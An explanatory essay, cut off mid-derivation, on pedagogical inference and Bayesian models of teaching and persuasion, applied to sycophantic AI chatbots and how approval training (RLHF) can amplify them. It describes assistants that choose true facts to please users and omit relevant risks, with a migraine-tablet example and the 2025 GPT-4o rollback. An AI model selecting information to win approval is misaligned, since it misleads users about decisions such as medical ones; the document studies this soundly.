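# Pedagogical inference and AI answers mistaken for helpful teaching

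## Why it matters how information was chosen

Pedagogical inference means drawing conclusions from information on the assumption that a knowledgeable, helpful source chose it to teach. It makes learning fast. For example, a visitor who trusts a guide learns from what the guide passes over as well as what the guide points out. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of this reasoning and tested them on adults and small children. It also matters for AI chatbots, because a chatbot's answer reads like an explanation from a well-informed helper, even though its training may have served some other aim.

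Suppose a woman with frequent migraines asks an AI assistant, in a hopeful tone, about a new preventive tablet. The assistant replies that the tablet reduced attacks in a large trial, that people take it only once a day, and that it costs less than the older drugs. All three statements are true. How confident should she now be that the tablet has no serious side effect?

That depends on why she got these three facts. If the assistant drew them at random from everything known about the tablet, they are a small sample and mildly reassuring. If a pharmacist who knew the research picked them to inform her, the omission of side effects is itself good news, because the pharmacist would have mentioned liver damage. If the assistant picked whatever would please a hopeful person, she would have read the same three facts whether or not the tablet damages the liver, so she has learned nothing about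 that risk.

Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, make the same point with an example about coffee. You are looking for the best cup in Paris. A tourist buys a coffee in one café and looks down at it. Véronique, who lives near you, does the same in another café far from home. Madeleine, also a neighbour, buys hers in a third, sees you, and nods at the cup. The three purchases look much alike as evidence, but the tourist probably chose at random and Véronique may just have been in a hurry. Madeleine was telling you that her coffee is good, so her café is the most likely to have the best cup.

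### Bayes' rule

A *hypothesis* is a claim that may or may not be true, such as "this tablet has no serious side effect". The *prior* is the probability a person gives it before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of getting exactly this evidence if the hypothesis were true, and the *posterior* is the probability the person should give the hypothesis afterwards. With h for the hypothesis and d for the data, Bayes' rule connects them:

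P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses under consideration, including h, so that the posteriors add up to one. The likelihood, P(d | h), depends on how the source chooses its facts, so the same facts can support a different conclusion if the source chose them differently.

Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose there are ten findings on the tablet, and either all ten are favourable or nine are favourable and the tenth reports liver damage. The woman initially gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance. If all ten are favourable, any three she sees will be favourable. If one reports liver damage, her chance of seeing three favourable findings depends on how the three were chosen.

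| How the source picks three findings | Chance of three favourable ones if the tablet harms the liver | Her posterior that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the ten | 70% | 59% |
| To inform her, omitting the liver finding one time in twenty | 5% | 95% |
| To please her, always omitting the liver finding | 100% | 50% |

The last row is the uncomfortable one. Three true and relevant facts leave her exactly where she began.

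### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

A learner's *sampling assumption* is her belief about the process that produced the information. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish three such processes and criticize most earlier models of learning for either ignoring the process or assuming random selection.

In **weak sampling**, the source picks items without regard to the truth the learner is trying to find, then labels them correctly. For example, someone points at a random object in the room, which happens to be a desk, and says "not a cat". Each of the n objects in the room has probability 1/n of being chosen, whatever "cat" means, so the learner can only use the label to rule out some meanings.

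In **strong sampling**, the source picks at random from the items that are true of the correct hypothesis. For example, a speaker points at a random cat in the room and says "cat". Each cat has probability 1/|h| of being picked, where |h| is the number of things in the room that the word covers. This favours narrow meanings. Suppose the room has three cats and two dogs, and a learner is undecided between "cat" and "animal". The probability of picking a particular cat is 1/3 if the word means "cat" and 1/5 if it means "animal", so one example raises her probability for "cat" from 50 to about 63 per cent. Three independent draws that are all cats raise it to 82 per cent. Under weak sampling, the same three cats would leave it at 50 per cent, because both meanings give them the same label and the same chance of turning up.

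In **pedagogical sampling**, the source picks examples because they raise the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis. A father teaching his daughter the word "cat" shows her a thin Siamese and a fat ginger tom, then points to the neighbour's small dog and says it is not a cat. He could have truthfully labelled any animal on the street, but he chose the ones that rule out the wrong guesses she was likely to make. Shafto and colleagues express this as a pair of linked equations, one for the teacher's choice and one for the learner's inference.

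The assistant that selects information to please the migraine patient fits none of these. A teacher selects information based on what is true and what the learner might get wrong, while this assistant selects it based on what the patient already hopes or believes. The way developers train assistants helps explain why they might build one that behaves like this, even by accident.

### Training for approval

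*Approval training* means adjusting a language model so that its answers score well with human raters or users, or with a model of their preferences. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

First, people compare answers. The model writes two or more replies to the same question and a rater marks the better one.

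Next, developers fit a preference model, also called a reward model. This is usually another copy of the language model, altered to read an answer and return a single numerical score. The developers adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73 per cent prefer A, and if A scores three points higher, 95 per cent.

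Then the language model writes many new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write more answers like those that scored well. A penalty keeps it from becoming too different from the original model.

This recipe does not measure what readers come to believe. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and it is an especially poor one when an answer omits something important. A rater who has never heard of the liver finding cannot mark an answer down for leaving it out. She chooses between a clear, friendly reply with three correct facts and a gloomier one. If she knows the research, she may well choose the gloomier one. The preference model learns from whichever choices raters make.

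A small bias in those choices can have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised version of the last step, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting answers. For weak optimisation, this means having a higher average score. If a model agrees with a certain mistake 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, it will agree 54 per cent of the time after training with β at 1, and 76 per cent with β at 2. A model that almost never agreed before training changes little. The optimisation amplifies a bias already in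 the reward, and where the reward comes from human comparisons, Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to the people who made them.

The resulting fault is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only agreement that the context does not warrant. It lists the omission of relevant concerns as one form of sycophancy, so the migraine answer could qualify even if everything in it is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that a sycophantic model biases which data the user sees, whereas a hallucinating model adds falsehoods.

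*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that preference models sometimes score sycophantic answers above more truthful ones, and demonstrated sycophancy in five assistants then in commercial use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that one possible cause is egocentric bias, in which raters endorse answers that match their own beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

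A reward can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it. The newest measurements suggest that human comparisons contribute less to sycophancy than is usually claimed, and that their effect depends greatly on whom developers ask and about what. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how far answers agreed with the user in three public collections of human choices. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators across five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot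 Arena, compared with minus 2.3 in Community Alignment.

Human raters are also no longer the only source of pressure, because developers often use another language model as the judge. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judging criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than under criteria that played down the same values. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. In a separate test across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training.

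Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on these problems rewards correct answers in mathematics or code, but no program exists to check whether the three facts an answer gives about a tablet are the ones the patient needed.

Approval is only one possible objective. A company might also train an assistant for engagement, so that people talk longer or come back sooner, or let advertising decide what it brings up. These objectives can lead to different selections of facts. If the migraine patient had sounded suspicious of the tablet, an assistant trained to win her approval would have given her three unfavourable facts, while one working for the manufacturer would still have given her the three favourable ones. An assistant trained for engagement might have chosen whichever fact was most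 likely to prompt another question. Only tests can show whether a particular assistant selects facts in these ways.

### Two mistakes a reader can make

If the assistant chose its facts to please the patient, she can make two quite different mistakes.

One error is *selection neglect*, in which she treats the selected facts as if they were a random sample. In the table she moves to 59 per cent when she should have stayed at 50. Batista and Griffiths analyse this error in a user who reasons flawlessly from the data but assumes that they come from the world as it is, when the assistant has generated them to fit what the user just said. The "naïve" user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) makes the same mistake. In the paper's example, the day's news has two items, a study that finds no link between vaccines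 and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A user voices doubts about the flu shot, and a chatbot that says only true things but chooses them to validate her tells her about the allergic reaction. She assumes the choice was impartial, so she grows more worried and draws no conclusion about the item she never saw.

The other mistake is to treat the selection as teaching. The patient now assumes that a knowledgeable helper chose the facts for her benefit, so when side effects aren't mentioned, she concludes that there are none worth worrying about. This is *inference from omission*, and it brings her to 95 per cent. Shafto, Goodman and Frank illustrate it with a toy covered in tubes and knobs. Tim pulls a knob, the toy squeaks, and he stops. An onlooker wonders whether the toy does one thing or two. If Tim pulled the knob by accident, or only because he loves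 the squeak, she has no reason to favour either answer. If he is showing her how the toy works, she should conclude that it only squeaks, since he would have demonstrated anything else.

The inference is sensible when the source is teaching. Someone who treated a good pharmacist's advice as if it were chosen at random would miss most of its value. But approval training also produces an assistant's manner. Lambert credits RLHF with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that people have come to expect, and people would look for the same warmth and reliability in a teacher.

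A rise in confidence is not enough to show which mistake a reader has made. If the patient had worried that five of the ten findings were bad, instead of one, three random draws would all be favourable only one time in twelve under that worry, and selection neglect alone would raise her confidence to 92 per cent. A researcher could get better evidence by asking what she now believes about the findings nobody mentioned, or by giving her the same three facts but telling her in one case that they came off a shuffled list and in the other that a pharmacist picked them for her. She will give the same answer both times if she neglects selection. If she reasons as a pupil, the absence of bad news will reassure her far more when she thinks the pharmacist chose the facts.

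The two mistakes also call for different warnings. A reader who neglects selection needs to be told that someone or something selected the information. A reader who assumes a teacher selected it already knows this, but is wrong about why it was selected.

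## How a learner reasons about a helpful teacher

The pharmacist in the migraine example omitted the liver finding one time in twenty, but that figure was not based on evidence. A real patient has to work out for herself how likely a helpful source is to leave something out. Shafto and colleagues model how she could do this in the paper that distinguishes weak, strong and pedagogical sampling.

The model has a teacher, who knows the right hypothesis, and a learner, who does not. The teacher considers each true thing he could show her, works out how strongly she would then believe the right hypothesis, and favours the things that would bring her closest to it:

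P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each true item the teacher raises the learner's posterior to the power α (alpha), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

### How strongly the teacher favours the best example

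Shafto and colleagues show the arithmetic with a line game. The teacher has one of six line segments in mind and shows the learner two points, each labelled as on or off the segment. For one of the segments, only three labelled pairs are true. One pair fits no other segment, so it would raise the learner's belief in the right answer to 1. The other two pairs each fit one other segment as well, so either would leave her belief at 0.5. α determines how often the teacher picks the decisive pair.

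| α | Chance of the decisive pair | Chance of each other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| Infinity | 100% | 0% |

At α = 0, the teacher ignores the learner and picks at random from what is true, so random sampling is a special case of the model. At α = 1, he picks each item with probability proportional to the belief it would produce in the learner. As α goes to infinity, he picks only the best item, or chooses evenly among those tied for best. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 for all their results.

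A good teacher can reasonably be modeled as someone who gives the best example only half the time. He can identify the best example only if he knows exactly what the learner already believes and how she reasons. If he is slightly wrong about her, the example he ranks second may help her more, so a weaker preference for his top choice protects them both from his error.

### Solving the two equations

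The teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, and her conclusion depends on how he chooses. One way to resolve this circularity is *fixed-point iteration*. The learner first assumes that the teacher chooses without meaning to teach, for example by picking a true item at random, and works out what she would conclude from each item. She then supposes that he foresaw those conclusions and chose accordingly, which gives her a better guess at his choices and changes her conclusions. She repeats this step until another round changes nothing. She has then reached a *fixed point*, where his choices and her conclusions are consistent with each other.

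The equations usually have several fixed points, and the starting guess determines which one the learner reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when the teacher can give negative examples ("this is not a cat") and from strong sampling when he can't.

### Two corners of a rectangle

In the rectangle game, the teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board, and the learner tries to draw it from a few points, each labelled as inside or outside. Suppose the teacher gives the learner two points, both inside.

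Two such points are weak evidence if the learner takes them as a random sample. Shafto and colleagues divide the board into 6 × 6 cells and allow 196 rectangles, from 2 × 2 up to 5 × 5. If the points lie in opposite corners of a 3 × 3 rectangle near the middle, 25 of the 196 rectangles contain them both. Under weak sampling, the learner gives each of these a probability of 4 per cent. Strong sampling favours small rectangles, but after two independent draws she still gives the 3 × 3 only about 12 per cent. To be certain, she would need six particular points, four outside the rectangle to mark the limit on each side and two inside to show that it reaches that far.

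A learner can work out a rectangle from two points if a teacher chose them. If she expects him to mark opposite corners, only the tightest rectangle around the points fits, and if he expects her to draw that rectangle, opposite corners are his best choice. Each expectation makes the other correct, so together they form a fixed point. People who play the teacher do favour the corners. When the teacher gives a point outside the rectangle, the learner similarly assumes that he put it close to the edge, where it rules out the most alternatives.

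The two corner points also fit a larger rectangle. The learner rejects that rectangle by inference from omission, because a teacher who had it in mind would have put the points further apart.

### A treatment with a possible harm

The same reasoning applies to the tablet question, simplified to two hypotheses. H1 is that a treatment has a benefit and no serious harm. H2 is that it has a benefit and a serious harm. The user gives each a probability of 0.5. If H1 is true, the only true report is "benefit". If H2 is true, three reports are true: "benefit", "harm" and "both". The user asks about the treatment and hears "benefit".

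First, suppose she thinks the source picks at random from the true reports. Under H1 it is certain to say "benefit", and under H2 it has a one in three chance of doing so. Her belief in H1 is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Now suppose she thinks the source is teaching her, with α = 1. She asks what a teacher would say if H2 were true. "Benefit" would leave her belief in H2 at 0.25, while "harm" or "both" would raise it to 1. The teacher would therefore say "benefit" with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 1 + 1) = 1/9, so when she hears "benefit", her belief in H1 rises to 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.90.

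A teacher who foresees this has even less reason to say "benefit" under H2, because the learner would then assign a probability of only 0.10 to the truth. His chance of saying it falls to 0.10 / 2.10 = 1/21, and her belief in H1 after hearing it rises to 21/22. Further rounds of this reasoning continue to lower his chance of saying it and raise her belief in H1.

| Rounds of reasoning about the teacher | Chance of hearing "benefit" if there is a harm | Belief that there is no harm |
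|---|---|---|
| None (random true report) | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| One | 1/9 | 0.90 |
| Two | 1/21 | 0.955 |
| Three | 1/45 | 0.978 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

Her remaining doubt roughly halves with each round. After two rounds, the numbers are close to the pharmacist's, but here they follow from the teacher's aim.

Suppose, however, that the source says "benefit" whatever the truth. Then the report is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the right answer is 0.50. If the user hears "benefit" about a hundred treatments, half of them harmful, and reasons through three rounds each time, she will expect about two to be harmful when fifty are. Selection neglect alone would have taken her from 0.50 to 0.75. A single round of reasoning about a teacher takes her to 0.90, so a large error doesn't require long chains of reasoning about other minds.

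The result depends on both α and the number of rounds. With α = 2, she reaches 0.97 after one round. With α = 0.5, she reaches 0.83 after one round and settles at about 0.87 however many more follow, because a teacher with an α this low would still sometimes say "benefit" under H2. With α = 0, she stays at 0.75.

The starting guess also affects the result. If the user begins by assuming that nobody ever mentions harms, then "benefit" is the only thing the source could say, and her belief stays at 0.50. This is also a fixed point of the equations, and it is the correct one for the indiscriminate source, but a small change in the starting guess moves her away from it. Suppose she assumes that, under H2, a source with no intention to teach would say "benefit" 98 per cent of the time, and "harm" and "both" 1 per cent each. Her belief starts at 0.505, close to the right answer, but three rounds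 of assuming that the source is a teacher raise it to 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. Even if she knows that sources rarely volunteer bad news, she will soon be misled if she also believes that this source wants her to learn the truth.

### What the model assumes

The teacher in the model knows the right answer. A user who doubts that her source does should be less reassured by omissions. Suppose the source would certainly mention any harm it knew about, but there is a one in five chance that it doesn't know about this one. Then it says "benefit" under H2 one time in five, and her belief in H1 should rise only to 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83.

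Teacher and learner must also have the same hypotheses in mind. A pharmacist might not mention pregnancy because his customer is a man of seventy, and the man might then tell his pregnant granddaughter that the tablet is safe. The pharmacist's advice suited the question he thought he was answering, but he wasn't considering any hypotheses about pregnancy, so his silence gives no information about whether the tablet is safe for her.

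Equal priors matter for a similar reason. The teacher predicts what the learner will conclude from each item, so he needs to know what she believed beforehand. If he thinks she already knows about a common side effect, he may tell her something else instead. She can learn from what he left out only if she knows what he could have said. In the example, she has a complete list of the reports that would be true under each hypothesis, but few people have such a list for a medicine.

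Shafto and colleagues' model is a computational-level account, meaning that it specifies which conclusions would be rational and leaves open how the mind reaches them. They do not claim that people run through the rounds in their heads, and a person could reach much the same answer from habit. Shafto and colleagues suggest that someone who has taught a subject may remember which examples suit which ideas, and later use that memory as a learner instead of working through the recursion. A chatbot user might likewise have learned from years of dealing with pharmacists and teachers that helpful people mention dangers, in which case she would need no theory of what the chatbot expects her to think.

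### Cooperative inference

Shafto and others at Rutgers University have since generalized the two equations into a theory they call *cooperative inference*. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) keep α at 1 and give the teacher his own prior over the items he might show. When all the priors are equal, the rounds of reasoning become simple arithmetic on a table.

The table has a row for each report and a column for each hypothesis, with a 1 where the report is true under the hypothesis and a 0 where it is false. In the treatment example, the "benefit" row is 1, 1, and the "harm" and "both" rows are 0, 1. Dividing each column by its total gives the probabilities with which the source chooses each report, and the first division gives those of the random source. Dividing each row by its total then gives the probabilities the learner assigns to the hypotheses. Repeating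 the two steps produces the same sequence as before (0.75, 0.90, 0.955 and so on). This procedure is called Sinkhorn iteration.

Yang and colleagues also measure how well a pair communicates by the average probability the learner gives to the hypothesis the teacher had in mind. In the treatment example, a source that picks at random and a learner who knows this score 0.75, while a teacher and a learner who reason to the limit score 1. With a source that always says "benefit", every learner scores 0.5, because any probability she gives to H1 raises her score when there is no harm and lowers it by the same amount when there is. A user who assumes the source is a teacher therefore scores no worse than one who assumes nothing. Her confidence is the problem, because when the treatment is harmful, she is nearly certain that it isn't.

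Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) prove in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that the procedure converges for any finite table. One of their examples is nearly the same as the treatment example with the report "both" removed. The learner's belief goes from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.875, and approaches 1 more slowly than when "both" is available, because a teacher with bad news has only one report to give.

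This certainty is a special case. It arises because no truthful source could say "harm" under H1, so "benefit" is the only report that can single out H1. Suppose instead that the source cites one clinical trial, and that 80 per cent of trials are favourable for a safe treatment and 40 per cent for a harmful one. If the source picks a trial at random and it is favourable, the learner's belief in safety is 0.67. If the learner instead assumes a teacher with α = 1 and reasons to the limit, that belief rises only to 0.71. Wang and colleagues show that the end point depends on ratios in the starting table that the procedure never changes, in this case (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6. A learner can therefore draw a much stronger conclusion from a missing warning than from a favourable trial, provided that a safe treatment would never have received the warning.

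### When teacher and learner do not match

No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so the theory has to work when the teacher's and learner's beliefs differ slightly. Wang and colleagues show that small differences in the starting table produce small differences in the result, but the kind of difference also matters. In one of their examples with three reports and three hypotheses, changing an entry from 1 to 1.5 moves the final probabilities by at most 0.034. Changing an entry from 0 to 0.5, which makes a previously impossible report possible, moves them by up to 0.155.

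Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extend this to differences in priors as well as in the table. They treat teaching as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least effort, and apply it to the learner's beliefs. Their parameter λ corresponds to α. They prove that a high λ magnifies disagreements over which item best matches which hypothesis. As λ grows, the teacher and the learner each rely more completely on their own matching, until they fail to understand each other at all. In simulations with 50 items and 50 hypotheses, the loss from a mismatch grew as λ rose from 0.1 to 40. This supports the case for a teacher who doesn't always choose the single best example.

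The same work compares reasoning to the limit with stopping after one step, which many related models of language and robotics do. In simulations with 100 items and 100 hypotheses, the researchers altered 3 per cent of one partner's table. Pairs who reasoned to the limit lost less than pairs who stopped early. How far people reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues fitted both versions to an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller in which people heard "some of the apples are red" and bet on how many of three apples were red. Both versions captured the main result, that listeners take "some" to mean "not all", so it doesn't show which is closer to human reasoning. For statements with numbers, such as "two of the apples are red", reasoning to the limit gives the exact reading that people use, while one step leaves some ambiguity.

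Extra rounds protect a teacher and learner who want the same thing and differ slightly in what they believe, but they have the opposite effect on the user in the treatment example. When the source answers "benefit" regardless, each round moves her further from 0.50.

Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, study a teacher who gives one item at a time and adapts to what the learner currently believes. If the teacher knows the truth and the learner's prior, and the two share the same table apart from harmless rescaling, the learner's belief converges on the truth. In most of their simulations, it does so faster than with ordinary Bayesian learning from random data.

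They then gave the teacher a mistaken idea of the learner's prior. Her average final belief in the truth fell roughly in line with the size of the mistake. They conjecture that, for small mistakes, the shortfall is at most the size of the mistake divided by the teacher's estimate of the probability she first gave to the truth. A teacher should therefore be most careful when he thinks the learner initially found the truth unlikely.

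Wang and colleagues prove a more worrying result, mainly to speed up these simulations. Suppose the items arrive at random, without regard to the truth, and the learner treats every one as a lesson from a teacher who is adapting to her. In the long run she becomes certain of one hypothesis, and her chance of settling on any particular one equals the probability she gave it at the start. More conversation therefore makes her more certain but no more likely to be right. For example, if she starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely, she ends up certain of the wrong one half the time.

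Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that claims about cooperative communication have a sound mathematical basis, even between humans and machines. Their proofs support this when both sides want the learner to reach the truth and their beliefs differ only slightly. The proofs don't apply to a source that always says "benefit", because under H2 the learner expects "benefit" with a probability near 0, while the source says it with a probability of 1.

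Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner might infer a source's helpfulness, α, from its examples. This would be useful against a careless source. But the lowest value of α they consider is 0, which describes a source that picks at random from what is true, and on that assumption the user still assigns a probability of 0.75 to the treatment having no serious harm. To get back to 0.50, she has to consider a source that chooses its examples for some purpose other than teaching, which their model doesn't include.

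## What the models predict when the source seeks approval

Economists have long studied sources with aims of their own. In their standard case, a salesman wants to make the sale whether or not the product is good, and the buyer knows this. If she reasons perfectly, he can hide nothing from her under some conditions, but those conditions are hard to meet in a conversation with a chatbot.

### The salesman and the sceptical buyer

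*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has a set of facts about his product. He can report or conceal each fact and be as vague as he likes, but he cannot say anything false, perhaps because the law forbids it or the buyer can check. His commission rises with the amount she buys, and she buys more if she thinks the product is better.

Milgrom proves that a source who seeks approval ends up revealing everything that matters to the listener's decision, even though he could withhold the bad news. Suppose products have safety grades from 1 to 10, and each seller can either prove his grade or keep quiet. Sellers with a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that a quiet seller has a 9 at best and probably less, so sellers with a 9 do better to prove their grade too. The same argument applies to the 8s, and so on down to the 1s, for whom proving the grade makes no difference.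 Economists call this *unravelling*.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always tell everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who understands this strategy has opinions that are right on average, and since they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

Milgrom's buyer protects herself by assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". A pupil is reassured when a teacher doesn't mention side effects, but the buyer would take the same silence from a salesman to mean that the side effects are terrible.

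But suspicion only works if the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but the user in the treatment example can't. A seller with a safe treatment can only say "benefit", and a seller with a harmful one can say the same, so nothing unravels and the sceptical user stays at 0.50. Doubt about what the seller knows has a similar effect, because a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news.

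The buyer must also have time to hear everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones he has room for. The buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one he reported. That keeps her from being fooled, but she doesn't learn the missing facts. A migraine patient this sceptical would rightly stay at 50 per cent, but she would still not know whether the tablet harms the liver.

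Finally, the buyer has to know the source's goal. This is easy with a salesman, who always wants her to think well of the product. With a source that seeks approval, she has to suspect that it left out bad news if she voiced a hope, or good news if she voiced a fear, and she may not remember voicing either.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

In Milgrom's model, the salesman influences the buyer by concealing information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation but can still influence the judge by choosing which investigation to run. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness.

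Everyone agrees at the start that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she would acquit them all. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor, who wants convictions regardless of guilt, does best with a test that comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that gives 60 "guilty" results, 30 from guilty people and 30 from innocent ones. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent for each of the 60, and convicts them all.

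The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the test and why, and she believes exactly what its results warrant. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to her initial 30 per cent, which they do, with 60 cases at 50 per cent and 40 at zero. Within that limit, the prosecutor spreads them so that as many cases as possible just reach the level at which she convicts. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the results.

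Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in this way whenever the receiver wouldn't already do what the sender wants and a slight change in belief wouldn't change the receiver's decision. Many decisions people bring to a chatbot are like that, such as whether to take a pill or send an angry email.

The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect. The judge sees the design of the investigation before she hears the result, and the prosecutor is bound by it. A trained model is also committed in a sense, because it applies much the same habits of selection from one conversation to the next, but its users don't see those habits. The prosecutor's success shows that even someone who knows the strategy exactly can be swayed by it. A user who is wrong about the strategy is in a worse position, because her beliefs may not be right even on average.

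### Working out what a source knows and wants

Both models give the receiver a source whose aim she already knows. In ordinary life people have to infer it. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model how a child might do so while also learning from the source. The child hears someone call an unfamiliar object by a name, and has to judge three things together: the object's real name (s), whether the speaker is knowledgeable (k), and whether the speaker is trying to help or to hinder (h). With ℓ for the name the child hears,

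P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

A knowledgeable speaker has the right belief, b, about the object's name. An ignorant one has a belief picked at random from the possible names. The speaker then chooses what to say by a rule much like the teacher's:

P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h

The exponent h replaces α. If h is 1, the speaker favours names that lead the child to share his belief, as a teacher would, and if h is −1, he favours names that lead the child away from it.

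The model reproduces how four-year-olds behaved in four published experiments. In one, a puppet warned the child that an informant was "a big liar". The informant then pointed to one of two cups as the one hiding a candy, and four-year-olds tended to choose the other cup. With the best-fitting settings, the model's child is mildly trusting, giving a new speaker a 0.6 chance of being knowledgeable and a 0.6 chance of being helpful. Shafto and colleagues attribute the difference between three- and four-year-olds to a change in what children assume about helpfulness. Eaves later fitted such a model to studies across a much wider range of ages, and again found that reasoning about intent develops while reasoning about knowledge hardly changes.

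The model assumes a source intends either to help the child reach the truth or to keep her from it, and a flatterer intends neither. Once the child has identified a knowledgeable liar, she can use his answer by choosing the other cup. But a source that repeats her own guess gives her no new information, whether she follows it or does the opposite.

A source that always agrees can also pass a test of its accuracy. A sensible way to judge a new source is to ask it things you already know, and children in several of these experiments judged informants by whether they named familiar objects correctly. Suppose an adult tests an always-agreeing chatbot with five questions that each have two possible answers. If she mentions what she thinks each answer is, and she happens to be right every time, the chatbot will get all five right too.

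In a simplified version of the trust model, a knowledgeable helper is always right, a knowledgeable liar is always wrong, and an ignorant source is right half the time. If a user starts with a 0.6 probability that the chatbot is knowledgeable and a separate 0.6 probability that it is helpful, she gives a 36 per cent chance that it is both. After five correct answers, she gives it 97 per cent. If she then voices a hunch on a question she knows nothing about, and the chatbot agrees, she will be 98 per cent sure of the hunch. But a chatbot seeking approval would have agreed with any hunch, so she should be only as sure as she was before asking.

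The remedy is to allow for a third kind of source, the flatterer. If she thinks flatterers are as common as knowledgeable helpers, five agreements don't help her tell the two apart, because both would have agreed with her every time. To separate them, she has to say something she knows is false and see whether the chatbot corrects her.

In *Unifying pedagogical reasoning and epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto connect two lines of research that had developed separately: how children benefit from people who want to teach them, and how children cope with testimony that may be false. Neither covers a flatterer who says only true things, since the child has no false testimony to detect and no teacher to rely on.

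### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

The models of AI sycophancy published in 2026 centre on a source that seeks approval. Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. A user has seen initial evidence, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot then gives her a new piece of evidence, d₁.

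If the chatbot draws its evidence from the world, the user comes to favor the hypothesis closest to the true process over a long conversation. Each new piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood under each hypothesis to that hypothesis's running score, and the closest hypothesis ends up with the best score. If one of her hypotheses is exactly right, her belief in it goes to 1.

A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from p(d | h*) instead. It produces what she would expect to see if her guess were correct. She doesn't know this, and updates by Bayes' rule as if the evidence came from the world. Batista and Griffiths ask what she will believe afterwards on average, taking into account every guess she might voice and every piece of evidence she might get in reply. They begin by writing that average out in full:

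Σ over d₁ and h* of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀)

The part in square brackets is her new belief in h. The last two factors give the chance that she voices h* and that the chatbot answers with d₁.

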